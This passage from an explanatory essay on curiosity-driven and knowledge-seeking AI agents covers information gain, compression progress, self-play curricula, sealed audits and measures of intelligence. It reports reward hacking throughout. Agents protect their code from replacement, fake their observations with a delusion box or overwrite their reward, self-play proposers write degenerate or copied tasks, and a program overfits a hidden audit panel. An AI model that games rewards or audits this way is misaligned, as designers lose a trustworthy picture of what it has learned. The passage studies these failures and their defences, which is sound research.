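The knowledge-seeker also has reason to protect its code, since it can't choose good experiments after someone has replaced it. Ring and Orseau expect it to become more timid. But it needs more than survival, because a hundred safe steps in an empty room would teach it nothing, though they would earn the survival agent 100 points. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. They judge an agent by whether it does what its designers built it to do, so their conclusion does not cover its effects on anyone else.

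A theory of mortal agents also has to assign a utility to death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI to a broad class of utility functions, including those of knowledge-seekers. Some of the programs that AIXI considers stop producing observations, and one interpretation treats this as the agent's death. The original knowledge-seeker's utility is minus a weight, so it is always negative. If death had a utility of zero, the agent would prefer it to any amount of learning. Adding 1 to the utility of every life that continues would remove this incentive. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the end of observations corresponds to death, and they also examine rules that treat it as ignorance.

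### Entropy and information

The 2011 knowledge-seeker works only in worlds without chance. Orseau told Muehlhauser that in other worlds it might stare at the static on a detuned television forever, and he accepted that one could call this a form of self-delusion. An agent rewarded for prediction error has the same weakness.

The problem is that an observation can be unpredictable for two reasons. The agent may not know which program is true, or the true program may involve chance. An *entropy-seeking* agent maximises the total unpredictability of what it will observe, measured in bits. An *information-seeking* agent subtracts the part that comes from chance:

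expected information gain = entropy of the agent's prediction − average entropy under each hypothesis

The coin from the earlier section, which is equally likely to be fair or to land heads every time, illustrates the difference. The agent assigns heads a probability of 3/4, so its prediction has an entropy of 0.81 bits. The next toss has an entropy of 1 bit if the coin is fair and 0 if it always lands heads, so the average is 0.5 bits.

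| Coin | Entropy of the next toss | Part due to chance | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair or always heads | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Known to be fair | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Known to land heads | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The entropy-seeker picks the coin it knows to be fair, even though it can learn nothing from that coin, while the information-seeker picks the first coin. In a world without chance, the middle column is all zeros, so the two agents have the same goal.

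*Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) defined the information-seeking agent and showed that it does not treat noise as information and avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. Exploration is still not safe, because an agent may meet a trap it has not yet learned about. *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proves that a related kind of thorough explorer is almost certain to be destroyed or disabled.

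Entropy-seeking can go wrong in a second way, which *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) demonstrates with two possible worlds and two actions. The first action produces an observation only 10% of the time, but the observation is 0 in one world and 1 in the other, so it reveals which world the agent is in. The second action produces a 0 half of the time in both worlds, so it reveals nothing about which world the agent is in. If either action produces no observation, the world ends. If the agent applies the entropy formula directly to these probabilities, the first action scores 0.43 and the second 0.5, so it picks the uninformative one. If it first rescales the probabilities of the possible observations to add up to 1, the first action scores 1 bit and the second 0, so it picks the informative one.

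### What the agents eventually learn

AIXI learns to predict what follows from its own behaviour, but no amount of experience is guaranteed to teach it what would have followed from actions it never takes. If it believes early on that opening a certain door will lower its reward, it may never open the door and never discover its mistake. Orseau proposed the first knowledge-seeking agent partly for this reason, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*. The agent's only goal is to explore its world completely, so it needs no teacher to supply rewards. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that an agent with this single goal never has to choose between exploring and collecting rewards.

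Leike and Hutter summarise results showing that, in every computable world without chance, the value an entropy-seeker or information-seeker gets approaches the highest available, with probability 1. The information-seeker also learns to predict the results of actions it does not take, and Orseau and colleagues proved this for computable worlds with chance as well.

Roughly, this is because the agent has only a limited amount to learn. If the true program starts with a probability of 1/1,024, that probability can double only ten times before it reaches 1. Eventually, the agent expects to learn almost nothing from even the most informative plan. It expects to learn no more from any other plan, so it can already predict the results of plans it has not tried.

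This guarantee applies in the limit of an infinite lifetime, with no bound on how long the agent takes to learn. It also covers only what the agent can still find out. If the agent burns down a library before reading its books, the guarantee still holds, even though the agent will never learn what the books said.

### Can a computer approximate them?

Leike and Hutter asked how far these agents exceed what an ordinary computer can do. They think a useful ideal must at least be *limit computable*, meaning that a program can keep revising its answer and eventually get arbitrarily close to the right one, although nobody can tell when it has done so.

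They proved that, for both entropy-seekers and information-seekers that plan up to a fixed time, behaviour within any chosen margin of the best is limit computable. They proved only a weaker bound for exactly optimal behaviour, which may require a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that reports whether any given program will ever stop. They expect that nobody can improve this bound. Designers could therefore approximate a knowledge-seeker in principle, but the theorem puts no limit on the running time, so a single decision could take longer than the age of the universe.

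The same paper uses information-seeking as a means to reward. *BayesExp*, an agent by Tor Lattimore, explores for a while whenever it expects to gain more information than a threshold that falls over time, and collects rewards the rest of the time. Leike and Hutter constructed a limit-computable version whose average shortfall from the best possible reward shrinks to zero if it discounts future rewards suitably. The agent's final goal is still reward, so this theorem supports the instrumental claim but offers no protection against the delusion box. Thorough exploration would help the agent find the box, which would then be its best source of reward.

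### Tests in a grid world

Aslanides and colleagues built small versions of these agents and placed them in a grid of tiles. An agent starts in the top left corner and can move in four directions or stand still. It observes only four bits, which tell it whether there is a wall on each side. It loses 1 point for walking over an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall. Some tiles hold a dispenser that sometimes gives 100 points but looks exactly like an empty tile. The knowledge-seekers ignore the points and explore to learn the grid's layout.

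A demonstration that comes with the same software adds a tile that shows random observations and gives no reward. The entropy-seekers get stuck on it and fail to explore, while the information-seeker ignores it and explores as usual. If all four observed bits are random, the tile provides 4 bits of entropy at every step, whereas the walls around an ordinary tile can surprise the agent only until it knows them. The result agrees with the theory, but it tests whether noise distracts an agent, not whether an agent would rewrite its own inputs. The agents also chose among a prepared set of hypotheses about a tiny world, which is much easier than learning a model of a real one.

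### From ideal agents to real ones

The ideal agent's resistance to noise carries over best to real agents. In experiments by Hou and colleagues, a reward for learning progress fell to zero on random images even though the model was learned by a neural network. Resistance to faked observations is more fragile because a real agent, unlike the ideal one, may write a short program whose output it cannot predict. The box could then keep surprising it, like the machine in Yudkowsky's example that encrypts simple data.

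The convergence result also depends on the true program being among the agent's hypotheses. AIXI's hypotheses include every computable world, but a learned model covers far fewer. If the true program is missing, even an ideal information-seeker can become certain of a false hypothesis, like the agent that took a biased coin for a fair one. It would then expect no further information and stop investigating.

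Real agents can also forget. Orseau and Ring (2012) point out in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* that a real agent's memory is part of its environment, so the environment can alter it. If the agent lost its record of what it had set the box to show, it could once again learn something from the box.

Whether the agent would fake its observations also depends on how the designers build the goal into it. The ideal knowledge-seeker judges a plan by how many hypotheses it expects to rule out. In Schmidhuber's two-part design, the controller instead receives a reward, a number that represents the model's progress, and learns to increase that number. If such a controller became capable enough to plan how to overwrite the number, it would be in the same position as Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker. Faked observations would still teach the model nothing, but the controller would not need them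 because it could set its reward directly.

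## Can an agent earn learning rewards without learning anything of value?

An agent can earn rewards for learning things that nobody needs to know, even if it doesn't tamper with its sensors or its reward signal. It might build something that produces worthless patterns and then learn those patterns, or forget what it knows so that it can learn it again. Designers can prevent much of this by measuring progress on a test the agent does not control, but then they have to decide what goes into the test.

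### A device that reveals its own key

In 2009, Yudkowsky objected to Schmidhuber that science and art would not earn an agent the most compression progress. In the talk that MIRI published, he describes a device that would earn the agent far more by encrypting a regular stream of digits with a secret key and then revealing the key. *Unforeseen maximum* adds that the device generates its keys at random, so the agent can't know them in advance.

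Suppose the device encrypts a million 1s with a random 128-bit key. The result looks like a million coin tosses, so the agent needs about a million bits to store it. Once the device reveals the key, the agent can replace the record with a short program that encrypts a million 1s with that key. If the program and the key take 5,000 bits, the agent earns 995,000 bits of compression progress. Unlike the discovery of a law of nature, which happens only once, this process can repeat every day with a new key.

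The agent has learned only a 128-bit key that a machine picked at random, but its reward is thousands of times larger than the key because it had to store a perfectly regular stream as if it were random. Its observations are accurate, unlike those from a delusion box. The device and the key exist, and the agent does find a shorter description of what it has seen.

*Unforeseen maximum* uses the example to show more generally how a designer can wrongly predict what an AI will do. The designer thinks of a few options, finds that science scores highest among them, and concludes that the AI will do science. But the AI searches a larger set, and the highest-scoring option there may be one the designer never considered. People tend to miss such options because they look for ways of reaching a goal that they themselves would like. Banning the device may not help much, since the next-best option could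 be a machine that hides the regular stream behind a puzzle instead of a cipher. Tests during development may not reveal the problem either if the AI cannot yet build the device.

The argument applies to an agent that can build or find such a device. It is a much stronger objection to using compression progress as the final goal of a powerful AI than as a training signal for a robot in a room full of toys.

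### A million bits from a 20-bit seed

In 2010, Looks reported a similar objection from Steve Rayhawk that is easier to calculate with. A *pseudorandom number generator* is a short program that turns a starting number, the *seed*, into a long sequence that looks random. Rayhawk's example uses a seed of *n* bits to generate 2ⁿ bits, so a 20-bit seed gives 1,048,576 bits.

An agent that doesn't know the seed has to store the whole sequence of 1,048,576 bits. Once it reads the 20-bit seed, it needs to store only the seed and the generator. If the generator takes 1,000 bits, the reward is 1,048,576 − 1,020 = 1,047,556 bits. Each additional bit in the seed doubles the length of the sequence, so the agent can make the reward as large as it likes.

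Looks points out that this depends on how the agent counts computing time. Suppose it ignores time and counts only program length. Before seeing the seed, it can write a program that stores the first 30 digits, tries all 1,048,576 seeds, and prints the sequence from the seed that matches. Thirty digits are almost certainly enough to identify the seed, and they take up little more room than the seed. The agent therefore has a short description of the sequence from the beginning, and learning the seed barely shortens it.

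The trick also fails if the agent counts time in the way Schmidhuber's variant does, where each doubling of the running time costs one bit. Printing the sequence takes about 2²⁰ steps, which costs 20 bits. Trying every seed takes about 20 × 2²⁰ steps, which costs about 24.3 bits. Learning the seed then saves only the difference:

log₂(20) ≈ 4.3 bits

However, both calculations assume that the agent can find and run the search. A laptop can try a million seeds, but a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a computer testing a trillion per second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. Looks acknowledges that Schmidhuber designed the principle for agents with limited computation, and such agents can't escape the trick by searching.

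Looks's remedy is *weighted compression progress*, which takes into account how much the data matter:

reward = importance of the data × bits saved

If the pseudorandom sequence has an importance of 0, an agent earns nothing for saving a million bits on it, but earns 500 for saving 500 bits on a book with an importance of 1. Looks thinks people already weight learning this way, since they care more about faces and relationships than about arbitrary patterns. He considers the weighted version less elegant than the original but perhaps more practical.

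Weighting data only by its content would not stop an agent from earning rewards by encrypting a library and then revealing the key to itself. If designers gave a weight of 0 to everything that looks random, the agent would have no reason to decipher a historically important message. Designers would have to consider the data's origin as well as its content. Someone also has to judge that books matter and random sequences do not, and the definition of compression progress provides no basis for that judgment.

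### Forgetting and relearning

An agent that can forget doesn't need a special device to earn learning rewards without learning anything of value. Suppose its *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts, is 1.0 before it learns a pattern and 0.6 afterwards. A *signed* reward is positive when the loss falls and negative when it rises. A *clipped* reward replaces the negative values with zero, so an agent that repeatedly forgets and relearns the pattern is rewarded each time its loss falls from 1.0 to 0.6 and loses no reward when it rises again.

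| Step | Loss before | Loss after | Signed reward | Clipped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Forget | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Relearn | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Forget | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0 | 0.8 |

After a hundred cycles, the agent has 40 points of clipped reward and knows no more than when it started. Its signed reward is zero. Chartouny and colleagues' proposal to count changes in either direction as progress would do even worse, because it would also reward forgetting and give the agent 80 points.

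Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, confirmed this by having a model cycle between states. On average, the model ended up slightly worse, by 0.072. The signed rewards added up to exactly that loss, while the clipped rewards added up to 1.417. The experiment shows that such a cycle earns clipped rewards, but not that an agent would discover it. An agent that chooses its own lessons could fall into such a cycle by accident, because neural networks often lose old skills when they train on new ones.

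### Choosing what to be tested on

Signed rewards cancel only if the agent faces the same test before and after it forgets. A student who can choose a new subject for every test could learn a new card trick each week while her French gets worse, and every test would show progress.

Mittal and Gupta prove that an agent can earn learning rewards without learning anything of value when its model has two independent parts. The data the agent chooses depend on one part, and the test its designers care about depends on the other. The agent can then make progress on its own data at every step while its score on that test stays the same or falls.

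The researchers also measured the effect in an experiment. Agents scored on data they chose themselves appeared to improve by 29 to 30 points, but they improved by only 0.72 to 0.74 on a separate test. The self-chosen data overstated progress by a factor of about 40. When the researchers biased the data most strongly, scores on the separate test fell slightly.

Schmidhuber's original measure has the same weakness, because the agent's actions determine the history its models are tested on. Testing both models on the same history makes the comparison fair, but the agent can still earn rewards for learning about a history that isn't worth knowing.

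A model may also drift towards easy data without any reward for doing so. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes language models that write their own training examples. Without intervention, they write too many examples of skills they already have, and each new batch teaches them less. The remedy is to base new examples on the models' recorded mistakes.

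### Exercises that only look difficult

The clearest practical evidence comes from self-play between language models, where a proposer writes exercises for a solver. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), rewarding the proposer when the solver fails leads to unsolvable exercises, and rewarding it when the solver succeeds leads to trivial ones. Many researchers therefore reward medium difficulty. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) gives a natural formula:

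reward = 1 − 2 × |success rate − 0.5|

The proposer earns the full reward of 1 for a fair but difficult problem that the solver gets right half of the time. It earns the same reward for asking "Did my coin land heads or tails?", because the solver guesses correctly about half of the time no matter how much it practises. The proposer could keep asking about new coins forever. This is a version of the noisy-TV problem in which the proposer makes the noise itself.

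Real proposers do something similar. *Skill Self-Play* reports that this reward often leads them to write ill-posed or unsolvable tasks, and adds a filter that withholds the reward unless a task is well formed. In *KnowRL* (2025), the reward depended on consensus, and models raised it by proposing tasks that were too simple or needlessly complicated. Certain phrases also raised the reward, such as a request to generate images, because a text-only model readily agrees that it can't generate them.

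Proposers also repeat themselves. *OpenSIR* (2025) found that without a separate reward for diversity, a model kept writing problems of a few similar types. But a diversity reward can favour strange questions from which the model learns nothing. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) therefore gives a bonus for rare topics only if the measured success rate is between 50% and 90%. A question with two equally plausible answers might still earn the bonus, with a success rate near 50%.

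In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran self-play for much longer than earlier studies had. They wanted a model, the solver, to prove as many as possible of 3,323 mathematical statements in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. For each statement the solver could not yet prove, a proposer wrote an easier, related one. The proposer earned no reward for statements the solver never proved or found easiest. For the rest, it earned more when the solver proved them less often. In the full system, a third model, the *Guide*, also judged whether the new statement was relevant and clearly written.

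Without the Guide, the proposer eventually turned to long statements that joined many alternatives with "or". These made up more than 80% of its output, compared with less than 10% of the original statements, and its conclusions became nearly ten times as long as the originals. The solver could prove many of them, which gave it more material to train on, but the extra practice did not help it prove the original statements. Bailey and colleagues estimated that the solver would eventually prove 65.5% of the original statements without the Guide and 67.1% with it.

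That difference is only 1.6 percentage points, and the team advises caution about differences below 1.1. Even without the Guide, self-play did better than ordinary training on the original statements, so the degenerate exercises wasted effort but did not cancel the benefits of the useful ones. When the researchers also stopped showing the proposer the unproved statements, the benefit disappeared. The proposer still wrote many suitably difficult problems, but these did not help with the original statements.

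A more direct solution is to measure whether the exercises help. In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) selected mathematics problems that a small student model had failed to solve in 128 attempts. A teacher model wrote exercises, and a copy of the student trained on them for a few steps. The teacher's reward was the student's improvement on a sample of the hard problems, which the teacher never saw. For comparison, they trained other teachers to write exercises that the student solved about half the time.

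Compared with training on the hard problems alone, the best exercises from the measured-improvement method raised the share of problems the student solved at least once in 32 attempts by 9.3 percentage points on one collection and 4.2 on another. The teachers trained for medium difficulty lost about 70% of the original model's variety, and some of their students' performance collapsed. Their exercises had correct answers 55% of the time, compared with 33% for the exercises that helped most, so choosing teachers by correctness would have favored the worse ones. The main drawback of measuring improvement is that each reward requires a round of training.

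### Progress on a sealed audit

Mittal and Gupta turned the idea of an independent test into a theorem about sealed audits. The agent may train on whatever it likes, but its reward depends only on a fixed distribution of examples outside its control:

reward = audit loss before the update − audit loss after the update

Write L₀ for the loss at the start and L₁, L₂ and so on for the loss after each update. The total reward after *T* updates is

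(L₀ − L₁) + (L₁ − L₂) + … + (L_{T−1} − L_T) = L₀ − L_T

Each intermediate loss appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels (a *telescoping sum*). An agent whose final loss equals its initial loss therefore earns nothing in total, whatever it did in between. If the loss cannot fall below some minimum, the total reward also has an upper limit.

This removes the incentive to build the encryption device, because knowing the key does not help the agent predict the audit examples and so earns no reward. If the audit included one of the encrypted streams, the agent could be rewarded for decrypting it, but only once. Because the reward is signed, the agent also loses as much by forgetting as it gains by relearning.

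The theorem assumes that designers can measure the loss over the whole distribution. In practice, they test the agent on a finite *panel* of examples, and the agent may do better on the panel than it would on others. Let Δ be the largest difference between panel loss and true loss for any model the agent could become. At the start, the panel loss is at most L₀ + Δ, and at the end it is at least L_T − Δ. So

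apparent progress ≤ (L₀ + Δ) − (L_T − Δ) = true progress + 2Δ

If the true loss falls from 1.0 to 0.6 and Δ is 0.05, the agent can earn at most 0.5, of which 0.1 is undeserved. The limit doesn't depend on the number of updates, because only the first and last losses matter. Mittal and Gupta wrote both proofs in Lean so that a computer could check them.

Everything then depends on Δ. For a limited number of possible models, a standard result in statistics gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

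Δ ≤ R × √(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

Here *R* is the largest possible loss, *N* is the number of models and *n* is the number of examples in the panel. In the experiments below, *R* was about 4.6 and a panel had 512 examples for each kind of puzzle. With 1,000 possible models and a probability of 95%, the formula limits Δ to about 0.47. Four times as many examples would halve that limit.

A large neural network has far more possible settings. Even a tiny one with 10,000 weights that can each be on or off has 2^10,000 possible settings, for which the formula gives a limit of about 12. That limit is uninformative, since the loss can't exceed 4.6 anyway. Other measures of a model's capacity can give tighter limits, but none of them helps if the model can memorise the panel. For large networks, the theorem's guarantee is therefore only as strong as the evidence that the model hasn't memorised the panel.

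Mittal and Gupta also prove that noise cannot pay forever. They measure loss by the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. For a fair coin, the average loss can't fall below 1 bit per toss, the coin's entropy. An agent that starts out 90% sure of heads has an average loss of 1.74 bits:

½ × log₂(1/0.9) + ½ × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 1.74

If the audit consisted of such tosses, the agent could earn at most 0.74 bits by learning that the coin is fair. Mittal and Gupta call the minimum loss the *entropy floor*.

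### How well the audit worked

Mittal and Gupta compared several rewards on puzzles in which a hidden rule transforms one coloured grid into another. A model could train on 24 kinds of learnable puzzle and 8 kinds of random noise. After each update, a program used the reward to adjust how often it chose each kind. The researchers repeated the test 20 times with 5,000 training steps each, and measured final accuracy on a sealed test panel.

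| How the program chose puzzles | Final accuracy | Share of training spent on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Only learnable puzzles | 0.391 | 0% |
| Progress on the sealed audit | 0.387 | 21.9% |
| Every kind equally often, at random | 0.376 | 25.0% |
| Random network distillation | 0.371 | 25.1% |
| Every kind in turn | 0.371 | 25.0% |
| Error in predicting learned features | 0.347 | 17.9% |
| Prediction error | 0.338 | 50.4% |

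The audit reward did better than every method that lacked advance knowledge of which puzzles were learnable. Its lead over random choice was only 0.011, but perfect knowledge of the noise would have added just 0.015, so there was little room for improvement. It still spent almost as much training on noise as random choice did, whereas the prediction-error reward spent half of its training on noise. The result is good evidence that audit progress avoids the noisy-TV problem, but weak evidence that it guides training much better than chance. The audit reward also had an advantage because the reward and the final score both came from sealed puzzles.

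In a further test, the researchers changed only how confident the model was, which altered its loss but left its accuracy exactly the same. An overconfident agent could therefore earn some reward by lowering its confidence, without solving any more puzzles. Well-calibrated confidence has some value, and the agent can earn this reward only once, but designers who want more correct answers would also be rewarding better calibration.

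The audit also has to stay hidden from the agent. When the researchers trained a model on a panel of 24 examples, it appeared to improve by 2.39 points but got worse by 1.50 points on fresh examples. In a more realistic attack, a program saw only its score on a panel of 200 examples but could try 8,000 changes. A student could do something similar by taking the same test thousands of times and keeping every guess that raised the mark.

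The program's apparent progress exceeded its true progress by 3.24 points, almost twice the 2Δ limit of 1.64, and the attack succeeded in all 20 runs. This is consistent with the theorem, because the limit holds only if every model's apparent loss is within Δ of its true loss, and the attack must have produced a model whose apparent loss was further off.

Several defences brought the difference below the limit. Testing on a fresh random part of the panel each time reduced it to 1.37. Rounding the scores, revealing the score only once, or reporting only substantial improvements reduced it to zero. The attack also depended on panel size, succeeding in every run with panels of up to 800 examples and in none with 3,200 or more.

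These defences make the reward less useful for training. Rounding hides small improvements that a learner may need to know about. A score that designers reveal only once can be used for a final evaluation but can't guide each update.

### Who chooses the audit?

*CompassPlay* (2026) illustrates what happens in self-play with and without a seal. Its method rewards a proposer if practising its exercise would change the solver's weights in roughly the same direction as practising a set of reference problems. This reward approximates progress on those problems without a separate round of training for each exercise.

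In one experiment, the proposer wrote programming exercises, while the reference set contained 32 mathematics problems that the proposer never saw. The solver averaged 58.4% on programming tests with this reward and 56.9% with the difficulty reward from *Absolute Zero*. On mathematics tests, it averaged 50.4% and 47.7%, respectively. Each average is over three training runs.

In another experiment, the proposer wrote statements for a solver to prove, and it could see a statement whose proof served as the reference. After 75 rounds, 96% of the statements that qualified for a reward were near copies of the one it had seen, and many differed only in the names they used. When the reward was for difficulty, fewer than 1% were near copies by round 40. The researchers suppressed the copying by reducing the reward for statements that resembled the reference.

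Hiding the reference set protected it from copying, but the researchers still had to choose it. They chose mathematics problems, and the solver gained more in mathematics than in programming. The other successful remedies also rely on people's choices. Sundaram and colleagues picked the hard problems. Bailey and colleagues supplied the target statements and wrote the Guide's criteria after noting flaws in the proposer's output.

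When designers reward signed progress on a sealed audit, the rewards telescope to the initial audit loss minus the final one. The initial loss is fixed, so the designers are rewarding final performance on a test they have chosen. All that remains of the original proposal is that the agent decides how to study and gets a reward along the way whenever its studying helps.

Mittal and Gupta accept that their theorem does not guarantee that the audit covers everything its users care about, or that an agent with a good score is safe. If the audit contains only grid puzzles, the agent earns nothing for learning chemistry and loses nothing by forgetting it. A broader audit would reduce this problem, but designers would still have to decide how much chemistry to include. Once the agent had mastered the audit, it would have no reason to learn more.

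Designers could keep the agent learning by replacing the audit, but then its rewards for learning and penalties for forgetting no longer cancel. If they switch back and forth between audits A and B, the agent can earn 0.4 by learning A, forget it while only B counts, and earn another 0.4 when A returns. Designers can prevent this by adding new material without removing the old, so that forgetting always lowers the agent's reward. But if people choose the additions, the agent depends on a list of tasks after all, and if the agent chooses them, it can add questions about coin tosses.

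## Can learning ability be measured without choosing the tasks?

Someone has to choose the tasks in a sealed audit. A measure of learning ability that held for every task would make that choice unnecessary, but a theorem rules out the simplest version, which weights all possible problems equally. Under that weighting, every learner has the same average score, so any ranking of learners depends on giving some problems more weight than others. Researchers have tried to choose the weights on general grounds, such as simplicity, or to measure some property of the agent's behaviour instead.

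### No free lunch

Suppose three lamps stand in a row, each on or off. A learner sees the first two and guesses the third. One learner, the copier, always guesses that the third lamp matches the second. Another, the switcher, always guesses that it differs.

| How often the third lamp matches the second | Copier's accuracy | Switcher's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
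| 20% | 20% | 80% |

The ranking reverses between the top row and the bottom row. In the middle row, all eight patterns of lamps are equally likely, and the learners tie. A cleverer learner would do no better. For example, one that checks whether the first two lamps match, and expects the second and third to do the same, is right about on-on-on, off-off-off, on-off-on and off-on-off, which is again four patterns out of eight. Whatever the first two lamps show, two patterns remain, and the third lamp is on in one and off in the other, so every guess is right half of the time.

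This is a small case of the *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) that if all ways of sorting examples into two classes count equally, every learner averages 50% on examples it has not seen. Being unsure how much each problem should count doesn't help either. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) compares search methods over all possible weightings of problems and finds that a method that does better under some does correspondingly worse under the rest, just as the top and bottom rows of the table cancel.

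Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, consider methods that search for the best of many options, such as the highest point in a landscape. All methods tie only if the set of problems includes every way of shuffling the heights among the locations, and if all these problems are equally likely. Neighbouring points have similar heights in real landscapes, but not in most shuffled ones. Igel and Toussaint report that practical problems are unlikely to satisfy the conditions for a tie. The no-free-lunch theorem therefore doesn't make all learners equally good in practice, but it does mean nobody can rank them without giving some problems more weight than others.

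### Weighting environments by simplicity

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a weighting that covers every task at once. They define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal measure includes every environment that a computer program can generate, each with its own rewards:

universal intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × expected total reward

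*K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, and the total reward in any environment is at most 1. AIXI weights its hypotheses in the same way, so it gets the highest possible score.

The agent doesn't know in advance which environment it is in, so it has to learn, and a faster learner usually collects more reward. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion, would score very low because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter argue that a very basic learner, which only keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action, would score higher because it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment.

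Legg and Hutter justify the weighting by *Occam's razor*, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already reward its use. For example, the expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula also fits the first four numbers and continues with 58. They argue that the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply to their measure because they don't weight all environments equally.

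*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the definition of universal intelligence. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments need programs of more than 100 bits, yet the score depends almost entirely on the few that need 100 or fewer. No computer can calculate *K* exactly, so any practical test would have to approximate it. The measure also still relies on tasks, because each environment comes with its own rewards and the score is a weighted average over all computable tasks.

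### The choice of programming language

A program's length depends on the programming language, which theorists call the *reference machine*, so the choice of language affects an environment's weight, 2^(−K). Legg and Hutter thought the choice mattered little, because a program in one language can run in another with a translator that adds a fixed number of bits. But ten extra bits divide an environment's weight by 1,024, even though they would barely lengthen the description of a million-bit record.

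Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how much damage this can do. Suppose AIXI, built with an ordinary language, would go left first, and that in some environment going left first brings a reward of 0 forever, while any other first move brings the maximum forever. In a suitable language, the program for this environment is so short that the environment gets 99.9% of the total weight. Under that weighting, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that goes right first scores at least 0.999. Every other environment keeps a thousandth of its earlier weight, as if its program had grown by about ten bits.

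They also proved the reverse. For any policy that a computer can carry out, even doing nothing, some language gives it a score as close to the maximum as one likes. The proof uses an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. If this environment has most of the weight, no agent can score much higher than one that always follows the policy.

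Leike and Hutter call such languages unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. Designers could require every language to have a short translator to and from a standard language, but then they would have to choose the standard. An earlier attempt to rank languages by how easily they can simulate one another failed because the calculation has no stable solution.

The problem is less serious for learners that only predict. A predictor sees the right answer at every step, whatever it guessed, so in a computable world without chance, using a different language changes the maximum number of mistakes it can make only by a fixed amount. An agent such as AIXI sees only the results of the actions it takes, so a mistaken belief about actions it hasn't tried can last forever.

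Theorists can avoid weights by requiring an agent to do as well as possible in the long run, whichever environment it is in. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves a result of this kind for *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts on it for a while. But the requirement has no deadline, so an agent that needs a million years meets this criterion just as one that needs a day does. It therefore leaves out speed, which is what learning ability is supposed to measure. Leike and Hutter add that an agent can satisfy a version of the criterion by walking into a trap, because once nothing it does makes any difference, it is doing as well as possible.

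### What real problems have in common

Real problems are not arbitrary, and many researchers think this answers the no-free-lunch theorem. Lamps usually stay as they are, so the copier is the better learner in most buildings. Goldblum and colleagues make this argument by pointing out that real data sets can usually be compressed a great deal, whereas at most one in 512 random strings can be shortened by ten bits or more.

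They also tested whether one kind of learner can exploit this structure in different fields. They rearranged tables of data, such as records of airline delays and clicks on advertisements, into images and trained networks designed for pictures on them. The networks still preferred the correct labels to random ones, although the tables had no spatial structure. The language model GPT-3 favoured simple number sequences over complicated ones, and so did untrained language models with random weights. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that one flexible learner with a preference for simplicity can do well on a wide range of problems.

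This is a good reason to reject equal weights, but it doesn't determine which unequal weights to use. Two learners may both prefer simple patterns, while one learns faster from images and the other from text. Their ranking then depends on how much weight images get relative to text. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) similarly argues that a learning method can be justified relative to a set of assumed models, but that no set of models works well in every situation.

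Legg and Hutter also co-wrote a Google DeepMind report, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which uses universal intelligence as a guide without applying it literally. The report suggests that anyone who finds the class of all computable tasks too broad could limit it to tasks of present and future human interest. That would suit most designers, but someone would again have to choose the tasks.

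### Efficiency in acquiring skill

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles, accepts that choice and tries to control for everything else that makes a system look clever. A program may play a game well because it has practised for the equivalent of centuries, or because its programmers built in what they knew. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, published in 2019, Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill over a given range of tasks. In simplified form:

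intelligence = average over tasks of (value of the task × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience)

*Difficulty of generalising* is high when the test differs greatly from anything in training. *Prior knowledge* is how much of the solution the system had at the start, and *experience* is how much relevant information it received while learning.

Suppose two programs reach the same skill on a task with a value of 1 and a difficulty of 60. Both start with 10 units of prior knowledge. The first needs 20 units of experience and scores 60/(10 + 20), or 2. The second needs 50 and scores 60/(10 + 50), or 1. If the first program had started with 50 units of prior knowledge, it would have scored 60/(50 + 20), or about 0.86, and the second would have ranked higher.

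Chollet defines these quantities in terms of program length, so nobody can calculate them exactly, and they too depend on the choice of programming language. In practice, test designers approximate the controls by writing new tasks that nobody can have practised and trying to require only knowledge that almost everyone has, such as the fact that objects don't vanish when something moves in front of them.

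### ARC-AGI-3

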